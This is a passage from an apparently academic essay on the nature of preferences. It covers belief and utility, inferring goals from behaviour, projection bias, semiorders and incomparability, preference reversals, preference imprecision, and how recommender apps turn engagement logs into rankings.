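Offering her more bets doesn't help. Take any bet that gives her x pounds in the rain and y pounds in the dry, counting losses as negative. If p is 0.4 and money matters equally, the bet is worth 0.4x + 0.6y to her. If p is 4/7 and money matters half as much in the rain, it is worth

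4/7 × ½x + 3/7 × y = 5/7 × (0.4x + 0.6y).

Every bet is worth five-sevenths as much on the second description as on the first, so the bets rank in the same order on both.

An economist who treats probability and utility only as summaries of choices can say that 0.4 and 4/7 are two ways of describing one pattern, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that there is no further fact to find. Thoma writes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophical decision theorists take probabilities and utilities to describe mental states that do not reduce to choices. They seem to be right about this woman, who either expects rain or doesn't. Anyone who needs beliefs to describe the options, as Thoma does, can hardly deny that there is a fact about what the woman believes.

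We could find out by asking her, or by fixing her belief. Suppose she accepts that the chance of rain on a certain day next April is one half. If money matters to her equally whether or not it rains, she will pay up to £50 for the same bet, but if it matters half as much in the rain, she will pay only about £33. We can then work out from the price how much money matters to her in the rain, provided that she really believes the chance is one half.

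*Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* shows how an assumption about belief can let us infer a preference from an otherwise puzzling choice. After six heads in a row, a man asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he asks for the reverse. If he commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks a run of one side makes the other more likely, he is asking for blueberries on the result he expects each time, so he probably prefers them. If we suppose instead that he just likes betting on changes, we can't infer from his choices which berries he prefers.

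### Goals and plans

People also make mistakes when acting on what they want and believe. A chess player who loses her queen didn't necessarily want to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could separate a person's goals from her skill at pursuing them, even if he knew what she would do in every possible situation.

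They describe the person with two functions. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, to represent what she wants. A planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and contains all her rationality, biases and blunders. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce her behaviour. For example, these three pairs fit a commuter who always takes the train:

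| Description of the commuter | Reward for train | Reward for bus | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the train and plans well | 1 | −1 | Take the option with the highest reward |
| Wants the bus and plans perversely | −1 | 1 | Take the option with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Take the train whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, is strange enough. If a reward function and a planner fit someone's behaviour, reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise gives another pair that fits. A person who wants something and pursues it well therefore acts exactly like a person who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible.

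Preferring the simplest description, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't rule out a commuter who wants nothing, or one who perfectly achieves her goals because her only goal is to do whatever she in fact does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the description. Any pair that fits the commuter's behaviour also generates that behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a line or two to that program is enough to describe either of these commuters, so both descriptions are about as simple as any that fit.

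A sensible description of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would also have to settle which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that both across and within cultures. The claim about length is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, because nobody can prove anything about the length of a description that nobody can write down. But even if they were wrong, simplicity would not help to pick out the sensible description, because its mirror image differs from it by little more than two minus signs and is therefore about equally simple.

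Nobody seriously thinks that the commuter is trying to catch the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone.

Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e to the power of its value. If the train is worth 1 to the commuter and the bus −1, she will take the train about 88 per cent of the time. If the values were reversed, she would take it only about 12 per cent of the time, so an observer who makes this assumption can soon tell which she prefers. But he will go wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. For example,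 he would conclude that a man who keeps failing to give up smoking strongly prefers to smoke. Some researchers therefore include particular biases in their models, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate them together with the preferences.

An observer might also look at how a decision comes about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the game, perhaps because she wants his money and judges from the cards that he will probably lose. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the winning pair. If Alice were a computer program, we might find out which by reading her code, but only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represented her estimate of that chance, and human brains have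 no such labels. We could also watch how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding. We would then know what she believes, but we would still be assuming that she plans sensibly.

### Means and ends

Much of the overlap between belief and preference comes from preferring things as means to an end. The commuter may prefer the train only because she thinks it will get her to work on time. Suppose arriving on time is worth 1 to her and arriving late is worth 0. If she expects the train to be on time nine days in ten and the bus seven days in ten, the train is worth 0.9 and the bus 0.7. If engineering works then lead her to expect the train to be on time only five days in ten, its value falls to 0.5 and she switches to the bus, though she cares about punctuality as much as before.

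In principle, we can find out whether someone wants a thing as a means by asking whether she would still want it if it led to nothing else. The shopper would not pay extra for brown eggs if she learned that they were no more nutritious. Someone who prefers the taste of brown bread would keep buying it even if she learned that white bread was just as healthy. In practice, people often want a thing both as a means and for its own sake. A runner may enjoy her morning run and also believe that it protects her heart. If she found out that it didn't, she might run less often but not stop.

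Preferences for things in themselves still depend on beliefs about what those things are. Suppose a woman who objects to eating horse is enjoying a stew when someone tells her it contains horse. If she stops eating, her preference has not changed, because she never wanted to eat horse and has only now learned that she was. If the stew also begins to taste worse to her, her belief has changed her liking.

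It can also be hard to tell whether an experience has changed a person's preference or corrected a belief. Suppose a man who expects to hate oysters tries one and loves it. He may have liked that flavour all along and been wrong about how oysters taste, or he may have acquired a new taste as he ate. If he had enjoyed something with the same flavour a week earlier, we would have some reason to think that his belief was wrong. Without such evidence, there may be no way to tell.

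Means can also turn into ends. A man who saved for forty years to enjoy his retirement may find at 80 that he can't bear to spend the money, even though he knows he will never need most of it. The distinction between means and ends still helps anyone who wants to influence people honestly, because it shows which preferences ought to change in response to information. If a shopper's preference for brown eggs stays the same after hearing accurate information about eggs, the shopper either doesn't believe it or wants brown eggs for some other reason.

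### What mood does to a choice

Mood can affect a choice in several ways. A listener who feels low one Sunday might play only slow, sad songs. Her mood may cause this behaviour directly, by making her too listless to change the playlist although she would rather hear something else. It might also affect her choice through her beliefs, by making her expect cheerful songs to annoy her.

Alternatively, her taste may depend on her mood. She might prefer sad songs when she is low and cheerful ones the rest of the time. This preference is stable, since it could stay the same for years while her mood changes every few days. Her music service would be right to offer her sad songs only when she is low.

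She may also be choosing a mood. If she plays sad songs because a good cry makes her feel better, then she prefers feeling better, and the songs are a means to it. A walk or a phone call to a friend might do just as well. If she found that the songs made her feel worse, she would stop playing them.

### Hungry office workers and cold-day coats

The best evidence on temporary states concerns hunger and the weather. Both briefly change what people want. Neither is a mood, but researchers can measure or predict them more easily than moods.

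In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered people at work in Amsterdam a choice of free healthy snacks (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (Mars bars, Snickers, crisps and coated nuts). Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, and could change their mind when the researchers brought it. Some people chose just after lunch, when they were likely to be full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The researchers also varied the time of day when people would receive the snack, which gave four groups. Each group started with 60 people, and the researchers analysed the results for 50 of them. Of the 200 people analysed, 116 were women.

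People were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack for next week if they expected to be hungry when they received it. That makes sense if their taste depends on hunger and they know it. But they were also more likely to choose one if they were hungry when they made the choice. Two people who will both receive their snack just after lunch face the same options and will probably be equally full when they eat, so it should make no difference if one is hungry when choosing and the other is full.

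Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones. In a common model of it, a person's forecast is a weighted average of what she will really want and what she wants now. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, and an apple is always worth 6. If she gives equal weight to both states, then while she is hungry she will forecast that a bar after lunch next week will be worth

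½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7,

and choose it over the apple. If she is full when she chooses, she will forecast 4 and take the apple. On this account her bodily state has given her a false belief about her future preference, so all three are involved in one choice.

The time of day is an imperfect measure of hunger, because people are also more tired in the late afternoon, and tiredness might push them towards chocolate.

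Read and van Leeuwen also found that people chose unhealthy snacks far more often when they could eat them immediately than when they were choosing a week ahead. Impatience could explain this without any change in hunger. Suppose that an apple gives a person 25 units of benefit when she eats it and 200 later, while a chocolate bar gives 100 when she eats it and 100 later, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. If she is choosing for today, the apple is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the bar 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the bar. If she is choosing a week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so the apple is worth half of 225, or 112.5, and the bar half of 200, or 100, and she chooses the apple. When the week is up, she will switch to the bar even if her appetite and beliefs haven't changed. A person who reverses a decision at the last minute may therefore be impatient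 rather than in a particular mood.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for the same bias in real purchases of cold-weather items such as coats. They studied returns, because people might order more coats on a cold day simply because they need them. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability that the customer would return the item rose by 3.95 per cent. The effect is small for such a large temperature difference, but it is in the direction that projection bias predicts. Customers who ordered on cold days seem to have overestimated how much they would want the item later, though some may just have shopped in more of a hurry.

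*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, which covers more than forty million vehicle transactions, reports that the weather on the day of purchase strongly affects whether people buy a convertible or a car with four-wheel drive. People keep cars for years, so one day's weather is a poor reason to choose either.

Hunger can also affect choices that have nothing to do with food. According to Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach*, researchers in Dundee found that people would normally wait 35 days for a reward to double, but only 3 days when hungry, and that hunger made people more impulsive even about rewards that would not relieve it. Their preferences may have changed, so that they cared less about the future while hungry, or they may have cared just as much and planned badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we can't tell which from their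 choices without a further assumption.

### Finding out why the student watched

The student's viewing record can't show whether she would have watched clips at midnight without her stress, or without her mistaken belief that they would help her pass an exam. To find out, someone would have to change the stress and the belief one at a time and see whether she still watched. The table gives the results to expect if only one explanation is true.

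| What changes | She thinks she is revising | She is stressed | She likes clips more than sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the clips are useless for the exam | Watches less | Little change | Little change |
| She does something calming before opening the app | Little change | Watches less | Little change |
| She is calm and the exam is over | Goes to bed | Goes to bed | Still watches |

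Each of these tests may change more than it is meant to. A message about the exam might make her feel guilty or remind her how late it is, so some students should get a message that only gives the time. Being calm might also make her judge more soberly whether the clips were useful. The app's makers would need to ask her, before and after, how stressed she felt and how much she expected the clips to help. They would also have to repeat the tests over many nights or with many students, since one person's bedtime varies for many reasons.

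If stress turned out to matter, they would still need to know how. They could ask her to rate her enjoyment on calm and stressful nights, since a taste that depends on stress should make the clips more enjoyable when she is stressed. They could also offer her soothing music, which might keep her away from the clips if she was watching to calm down. If she watched more under stress but enjoyed the clips no more than usual, and the music made no difference, then stress was probably causing her to watch without making the clips more attractive to her.

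Read and van Leeuwen's design would help separate a passing state from impatience. Students could decide on a calm or a stressful evening whether the app should lock at midnight a week later, and could then unlock it when the time came. If the stressed students were less likely to choose the lock, even for a night when they expected to be calm, that would suggest projection bias. If students who had chosen the lock switched it off at midnight even when they were calm and knew the clips were useless, impatience would be a better explanation.

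Even these results would not show which decision the app should respect. Someone who thinks impatience distorts choices will say that the student really prefers sleep and should keep the lock, while someone who thinks she is entitled to care more about tonight than tomorrow will say that at midnight she prefers the clips.

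## Whether the vagueness lies in the word or in the preferences

Suppose two friends disagree about whether the student preferred sleep at midnight. If one means what she chose and the other means what she would have enjoyed, they may agree about everything that happened that night, and using separate terms would end their argument. But if they used the word in the same sense, knew everything about her, and still found no answer, the vagueness would lie in her preferences.

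Philosophers distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has two meanings, and saying "riverbank" avoids confusion. "Tall" is vague because, although it has one meaning, no exact height separates tall men from the rest. Measuring a borderline man more carefully would not settle whether he is tall. We could decide to call a man tall if he is over 180 centimetres, but we would be making a rule rather than discovering a boundary.

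People who complain that preferences are vague may mean that the word "preference" has several senses, or that it has unclear boundaries. They may also mean that someone has no ranking of two options, or that her answers change from one occasion to the next. Using a separate term for each sense solves only the first of these problems.

### Indifference with a threshold

Utility theorists usually assume that indifference is transitive. Jamison and Lau (1973) point out in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that the usual assumptions imply an almost perfect ability to tell options apart. Nobody can tell cups of coffee apart that well. The thousand cups, each a grain sweeter than the last, are a variant of an example by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. His example has 401 cups, with the sugar increasing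 from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, and a drinker who prefers the first cup to the last.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, accepted that indifference can fail to be transitive and worked out a theory that allows for it. He called the resulting kind of ordering a semiorder. In its simplest form, the drinker has a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ, and

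A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ.

She is indifferent between two cups if their utilities differ by δ or less. Suppose each extra cube lowers her utility by 1 and her threshold δ is 0.5. She is then indifferent between cups with 1 and 1.4 cubes, and between cups with 1.4 and 1.8. But the utilities of the first and third cups differ by 0.8, so she prefers the first.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when strict preference obeys three rules:

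- Nobody strictly prefers an option to itself.
- If W ≻ X and Y ≻ Z, then W ≻ Z or Y ≻ X.
- If W ≻ X and X ≻ Y, then for any other option Z, W ≻ Z or Z ≻ Y.

The second rule holds because the two gaps add up to more than two thresholds. Swapping the worse options between the pairs doesn't change the total, so at least one of the new gaps must exceed one threshold. The last rule holds because W and Y are more than two thresholds apart, so nothing can lie within one threshold of both. Strict preference is still transitive under these rules, but indifference is not.

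That makes semiorders unsuitable for a harder case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A man has a pain device in his body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. The increase in pain is negligible, but he can never turn the device down. Every week he would rather have the money, but eventually he is in such pain that he would give up his whole fortune to return to 0. He strictly prefers each step to the one before and the start to the finish, which no semiorder permits. He might do better to judge each step by what it adds to the total rather than by what he feels that week.

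The number of differences a person can notice is not a reliable measure of how much they care. A professional coffee taster can distinguish more steps between one cube of sugar and five than most people can, but she need not care more about sugar. This is a problem for the economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal, made in the nineteenth century, to use the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit.

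A semiorder still leaves some borderline cases, because its threshold is a sharp line. A drinker with a threshold of 0.5 is indifferent when two cups differ by 0.50 of a cube and has a preference when they differ by 0.51. Real drinkers, however, only become more likely to notice a difference as it grows. Suzuki explains that psychologists define a just noticeable difference statistically, whereas Luce wanted a non-statistical counterpart. An experimenter who needs more realism can offer the same two cups many times and record how often the drinker picks the less sweet one. A stricter definition of "preference" would not help, because it would not make the drinker any better at tasting the difference.

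### When there is no ranking

People often have no ranking of some options because they don't need one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who knows which of five options she likes best can choose it without ranking the other four. When she does need a ranking but doesn't have one, the gap may be one of three kinds.

She may be able to fill it in exactly one way, because she has a preference that she has not yet worked out. She may be able to fill it in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Or she may be unable to fill it in at all, because she can't compare the advantages of the two options. One of the encyclopedia's examples of this last case is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

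A missing ranking violates completeness, so no single utility function can represent it. Using a reward model, which gives each of an AI system's outputs a single score, also assumes that no rankings are missing. The usual solution is to use a set of utility functions, so that a person prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two evening classes. She gives pottery, A, a score of 8 for pleasure and 3 for usefulness. She gives bookkeeping, B, a score of 4 for pleasure and 7 for usefulness. If the weight on pleasure is w, the value of a class is

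w × pleasure + (1 − w) × usefulness.

She weights the two about equally, but can't be more exact than between 0.4 and 0.6. The last column shows what happens if the pottery class gets a better teacher and its pleasure score rises to 8.5.

| Weight on pleasure | A: pottery (8, 3) | B: bookkeeping (4, 7) | Improved pottery (8.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
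| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

Pottery wins at some weights and bookkeeping at others, so she prefers neither. She isn't indifferent between them either. The pottery class with the better teacher beats the original at every weight, so if she had thought pottery and bookkeeping equally good, she would now prefer pottery. But she doesn't, because bookkeeping still wins at a weight of 0.4. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

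A slightly bigger improvement would not settle the matter either. Pottery beats bookkeeping at every weight only if its pleasure score rises above 10, and loses at every weight only if the score falls below about 6.7. Between those scores, she has no ranking of the two. If she were indifferent in the standard sense, any improvement to either one would make her prefer it.

The argument depends on anything better than pottery also being better than whatever is level with pottery. This fails in a semiorder, where a person notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds some threshold. Perhaps the woman does have a single utility for each class, and bookkeeping is above pottery by less than her threshold. A better teacher might then improve the pottery class noticeably without making it noticeably better than bookkeeping.

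We can test for this by improving the class twice. Suppose she strictly prefers a score of 8.5 to 8, and 9 to 8.5. By the last of Scott and Suppes's rules, she must then prefer either the twice-improved class to bookkeeping or bookkeeping to the original class. In the example she does neither, because at a weight of 0.4 the twice-improved class is worth only 5.4 against bookkeeping's 5.8, so no single utility function with a fixed threshold fits her preferences. Repeated improvements can therefore distinguish a missing ranking from poor discrimination, although one improvement can't.

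Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with utilities that are intervals or lists of numbers. Intervals are simpler than a set of functions but lose information. The original pottery class is worth 5.0 to 6.0 and the improved one 5.2 to 6.3. These intervals overlap, so they don't show on their own that the improved class is better. The set of functions does show this, because it compares the classes at the same weight. A list would keep both scores for each class, as in (8, 3) and (4, 7). If she prefers a class only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, that is like allowing every weight from 0 to 1.

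We can't tell from any of these representations which kind of gap she has. She may have an exact weight, say 0.57, that she could discover by thinking harder. In that case the set describes what she doesn't yet know about herself, and she will find that she prefers pottery. If instead she could reasonably settle on any weight in the range, she has no exact weight to discover. Someone who helped her choose would be helping to form her preference, though both of them might think they had found it.

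Someone who doesn't rank some of her options can end up worse off if she isn't careful. She might prefer an improved pottery class to the original but have no preference between bookkeeping and either one. She could then swap a place in the improved class for bookkeeping, and later swap bookkeeping for the original class, which she ranks below the one she started with. But she can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse than that, so having no ranking is not obviously irrational.

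### Vagueness or parity

The philosophers John Broome and Ruth Chang disagree about what it means for two things to lack a ranking. They write about which of two things is better rather than which one a person prefers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that betterness and preference seem to have the same logical structure.

In 1997, Broome argued that these cases involve vagueness. On his view, when the pleasure score for pottery is between 6.7 and 10, it is neither true nor false that pottery is better than bookkeeping, much as it can be neither true nor false that a man is tall. One standard way to develop this idea is to treat each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as an acceptable way of making "better" precise. A claim is true if it holds at every weight in that range, false if it holds at none, and otherwise indeterminate.

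Broome's argument starts from the edges of the range. Suppose it is definitely true that neither pottery nor bookkeeping is better in the middle of the range. There is surely no exact score at which pottery becomes better, so some scores just above the middle must be borderline. At those scores it is false that bookkeeping is better, but not quite false that pottery is. Broome thinks this advantage is enough to make pottery better, in which case those scores were not borderline. He concludes that the range can't have a definite middle and vague edges, so the whole range must be vague. Other philosophers, including Erik Carlson, have disputed the step from "not quite false" to "true", which is the part of the argument that most needs defending.

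Chang argued in 2002 that two things can be comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity. One of her examples compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Mozart is clearly better than a very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that we could compare Mozart with one sculptor in the series but not with the next, who is only slightly better. If that never happens, we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo. Since the small-improvement argument shows that they are not equally good, and neither seems better, they must be on a par.

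This reasoning closely resembles the argument that takes the coffee drinker from one cube to five. Both reach a substantial conclusion by repeating a step that seems harmless each time. Chang's conclusion may still be true, but anyone who distrusts the coffee argument has reason to distrust hers.

She also argues that hard choices don't feel like borderline cases. If a man is borderline tall and we have to decide whether to list him as tall, we may as well toss a coin. Someone torn between two careers will usually feel that a coin toss leaves the question unanswered. This is true of many hard choices, but the difference may come from what is at stake. Doctors would not toss a coin to decide whether a borderline patient counted as dead, even if they agreed that the word "dead" was vague.

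Both sides can use sets of rankings, so these don't settle the dispute. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz models parity with a set of rankings that a person may reasonably hold. In his model, two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. For a single person's preferences, Broome's view seems more economical, because it needs no new relation to explain why the woman hesitates between pottery and bookkeeping. But if she firmly says that she has thought it through, prefers neither and does not find them equal, parity describes her attitude better.

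The choice between these views affects how a researcher should use her answers. If her ranking is merely vague, the researcher can pick a weight of 0.5, as long as everyone knows it is a convention, but if the classes are on a par, that weight misdescribes her preferences.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People also give conflicting answers. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an average win of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an average win of $3.94.

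In their first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs. They later imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Seventy-three per cent put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite pattern was much rarer, so the reversals were not just random slips. Lichtenstein and Slovic found such reversals again among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but confirmed it in 1979.

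Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. If her prices show what the bets are worth to her, she is indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $3.80, and is indifferent between $3.80 and the safe bet. By transitivity she should prefer the long shot, but she chose the safe bet.

A common explanation is that when people set a price on a bet, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the chance of losing, but when they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects what they construct. If so, neither the choice nor the price necessarily reflects a preference the person already had.

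### How unsure people are

In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) let people say when they were unsure what they preferred. The final sample was 79 people at the University of Nottingham, who between them valued 33 lotteries. Each lottery came with a table of sums of money rising in steps of 50p. In each row, people could mark that they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure.

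One lottery gave a 60 per cent chance of £35 and a 40 per cent chance of £17. In the researchers' illustration, someone is sure she prefers this lottery to any sum up to £23, sure she prefers any sum from £27 upwards, and unsure from £23.50 to £26.50. She must also mark where she would switch from the lottery to the money, because the researchers paid people according to their choice in one randomly picked row.

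On average across the lotteries, 87 per cent of people reported a range in which they were unsure. The width of the range varied in a sensible way. In one series, the researchers kept the average prize the same but widened the gap between the two prizes from £4 to £24. The average range grew from £1.00 to £6.55, and was always about a quarter of the gap. In several other series, the range was narrower when one outcome was almost certain.

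These answers have the same pattern as the evening-class example. The person is unsure whether she prefers the lottery to £24, and just as unsure whether she prefers it to £26, though she certainly prefers £26 to £24. If the lottery and £24 were exactly equal in value to her, she would prefer £26 to the lottery. Her answers fit a set of utility functions, each placing the lottery's value at a different point in the range where she is unsure. But they also fit a single exact value that she can't identify, so they don't show that she lacks a ranking.

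Participants earned nothing extra for reporting their doubts accurately, and some may have reported a little doubt because they guessed that the researchers were looking for it. The regular pattern across lotteries makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, as does a link with behaviour that did affect payment. When participants valued a lottery a second time, after other tasks, their switching points moved more for lotteries with wider unsure ranges. Average range size accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between lotteries in how much the switching points moved. The link was much weaker for individual answers, but it remained after Cubitt and colleagues controlled for the lotteries' prizes and odds.

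In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked 500 people online a simpler question. Each person first stated the sum that was worth as much to them as a lottery, such as a 10 per cent chance of $20. They then said how certain they were that they really valued the lottery within 50 cents of that sum. In 83 per cent of cases they were less than fully certain. When the same lottery came up again, their uncertainty was similar (a correlation of 0.70). People who were more uncertain also tended to change their valuations more, but this correlation was only 0.27, so the question is a rough guide to how much a valuation will change.

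Uncertain people also responded less to the odds. They tended to overvalue lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large one. For each percentage point increase in the chance of winning, the valuations of people who were 50 per cent uncertain rose by about a third of a percentage point less than those of people who were completely certain. Enke, Graeber and colleagues have since measured this uncertainty in more than 30 experiments, including some about how much people work at different wages and save at different interest rates.

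### No preference, or a noisy report of one

Enke and Graeber explain their results with a model in which a person has a best answer but can't work it out exactly. She therefore settles somewhere between her rough estimate and a middling answer she would give without thinking, which they call the default. On average,

her answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and falls as her estimate gets noisier.

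The same formula could produce a preference reversal. Suppose a woman values bets at their average winnings. A 90 per cent chance of $4 is worth $3.60 to her and a 20 per cent chance of $17 is worth $3.40, so she chooses the first. When she has to name a price, her default is half the top prize, and λ is 0.75. She then prices the bets at

safe bet: 0.75 × $3.60 + 0.25 × $2.00 = $3.20

long shot: 0.75 × $3.40 + 0.25 × $8.50 = $4.68.

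A person can prefer the safe bet throughout and still put a higher price on the long shot, if defaults influence her prices but not her direct comparison of the bets. That isn't far-fetched, since she doesn't have to produce a number to choose. Noise can therefore lead to mistakes in a consistent direction, so Lichtenstein and Slovic's results don't prove that their students had no preferences beforehand.

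A defender of construction can reply that nobody has observed the $3.60 and $3.40. We could just as well suppose that the price was right and the choice was noisy. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's commuter, we need an assumption about how people make mistakes before we can say what they prefer.

Another experiment by Enke and Graeber gives some support to the noise explanation. They gave some people the odds as sums to work out, so that a 10 per cent chance appeared as (7 × 6 ÷ 2 − 11) per cent. These people were more uncertain, and their valuations responded even less to the odds. A 10 per cent chance is equally attractive however one writes it, so part of what looked like an odd taste for risk must have come from the difficulty of the problem. But the uncertainty question can't show whether people are unsure because they can't do the arithmetic or because they don't know what they want.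 Enke and Graeber say that their measure combines the two.

A repeated test gives a little support to the other side. If people were unsure only because they had not thought enough, their unsure ranges should have shrunk when Cubitt and colleagues gave them the same lotteries again. On average the ranges changed by about half of 1 per cent. However, people had little opportunity to reflect, because the second attempt came in the same 90-minute session and they had no chance to learn from the results.

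Both studies used lotteries, where some of the difficulty is plainly arithmetic. Choosing between pandas and pyramids requires no arithmetic, so the case for a hidden exact preference is weaker there. It seems that unstable answers have at least two sources, and that noise accounts for more of the instability when a person knows what she wants but finds it hard to calculate.

A longer experiment could help show whether people discover their preferences or construct them. Researchers could find several hundred people who were unsure whether to take a class in pottery or bookkeeping, and randomly assign half to think first about pleasure and half about usefulness. Everyone would then have several weeks to consider both and talk to people who had taken the classes. If most people had a preference to discover, the two groups should choose pottery about equally often. If they were constructing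 one, the question they started with might still affect their choice weeks later. But a lasting difference could also mean that some people had stopped thinking too soon.

### What a taxonomy would repair

The problem Ashton and Franklin describe is mostly ambiguity, and the taxonomy they hope for is the right remedy. If a researcher writes that an app changed a shopper's "preference" for brown eggs, a reader may not know whether it changed how he ranks eggs or what he believes about their nutrition. Better terms would make clear which one the researcher meant.

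Their own broad definition is also somewhat vague in the strict sense, since no exact point separates a faint reaction from "a sense of liking". This is probably harmless, because few practical questions depend on the faintest likings. A taxonomy would not remove this vagueness, and it would have even less effect on missing rankings and unstable answers, which can occur even when a person understands the word "prefer" perfectly well, as the woman with the two evening classes does.

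The student's case raises both problems. Separate terms would distinguish what she chose from what she enjoyed, felt and believed. We could still ask how she ranked clips and sleep at midnight, given everything she cared about. She may have had a definite ranking, or she may have thought so little about how much tomorrow mattered that she had none. To find out which, an interviewer would have to let her answer "I'm not sure", then ask again with the clips slightly better or the night's sleep slightly shorter.

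## What recommender systems record as a preference

A video app has to pick each clip in a moment, too quickly to interview the student, so it uses records of what she and other people have done before. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) divide the process into four steps. The app gathers candidate clips, predicts how likely she is to do various things with each one, combines the predictions into a score, and shows her the clips that score highest.

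### From a log to a ranking

Suppose the app can show her one of two videos at midnight, a prank or a lecture on her exam subject. It has recorded that she usually finishes pranks and abandons lectures. But she has given several lectures five stars, and she once said in a survey that she wanted more of them.

Finishing a clip resembles a choice, so an app that counts it as a preference relies on revealed preference. Finishing is weak evidence if the next clip starts by itself, since she may have finished the clip by doing nothing. The slides list a view only as a sign of exposure. A five-star rating is a report that she liked one clip, and doesn't compare it with others. Her survey answer is a stated preference, which may partly describe the kind of viewer she would like to be.

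From these records the app predicts what she would do if it showed her each clip. The figures here are invented.

| Predicted chance that she will | Prank | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Watch to the end | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Press "like" | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Say in a survey that it was worth her time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The first two rows contain predictions of hypothetical choices, or what Guala would call dispositions. These predictions can be correct even if she doesn't enjoy the prank. The app also learns from people with similar histories, so the predictions aren't purely about her.

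The app then needs a weight for each action. If finishing counts for 1 and a like for 2, the prank scores 0.60 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.70 and the lecture 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.40, so the prank comes first. If a like counts for 10, the scores are 1.10 and 1.20, and the lecture comes first. The lecture also comes first, by 1.10 to 1.00, if a like counts for 2 and the survey prediction for 1. Real systems use more signals. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

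The score works like a utility function, so it compares every pair of options, even when the student has no ranking of them. It also needs a weight for each action, such as counting one like as much as two finished clips. The app's staff, rather than the student, chose these weights, perhaps after testing which ones bring people back most often.

Anyone who says that a user prefers the top clip, all things considered, is assuming something close to Hausman's view of preference as a total comparative evaluation. But the app compares clips only with other clips, so even a perfect ranking could not show whether she would rather be asleep.

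*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general difficulty of predicting one thing while hoping to learn another. A recommender predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences, and clicks may not reveal these because people can click mindlessly.
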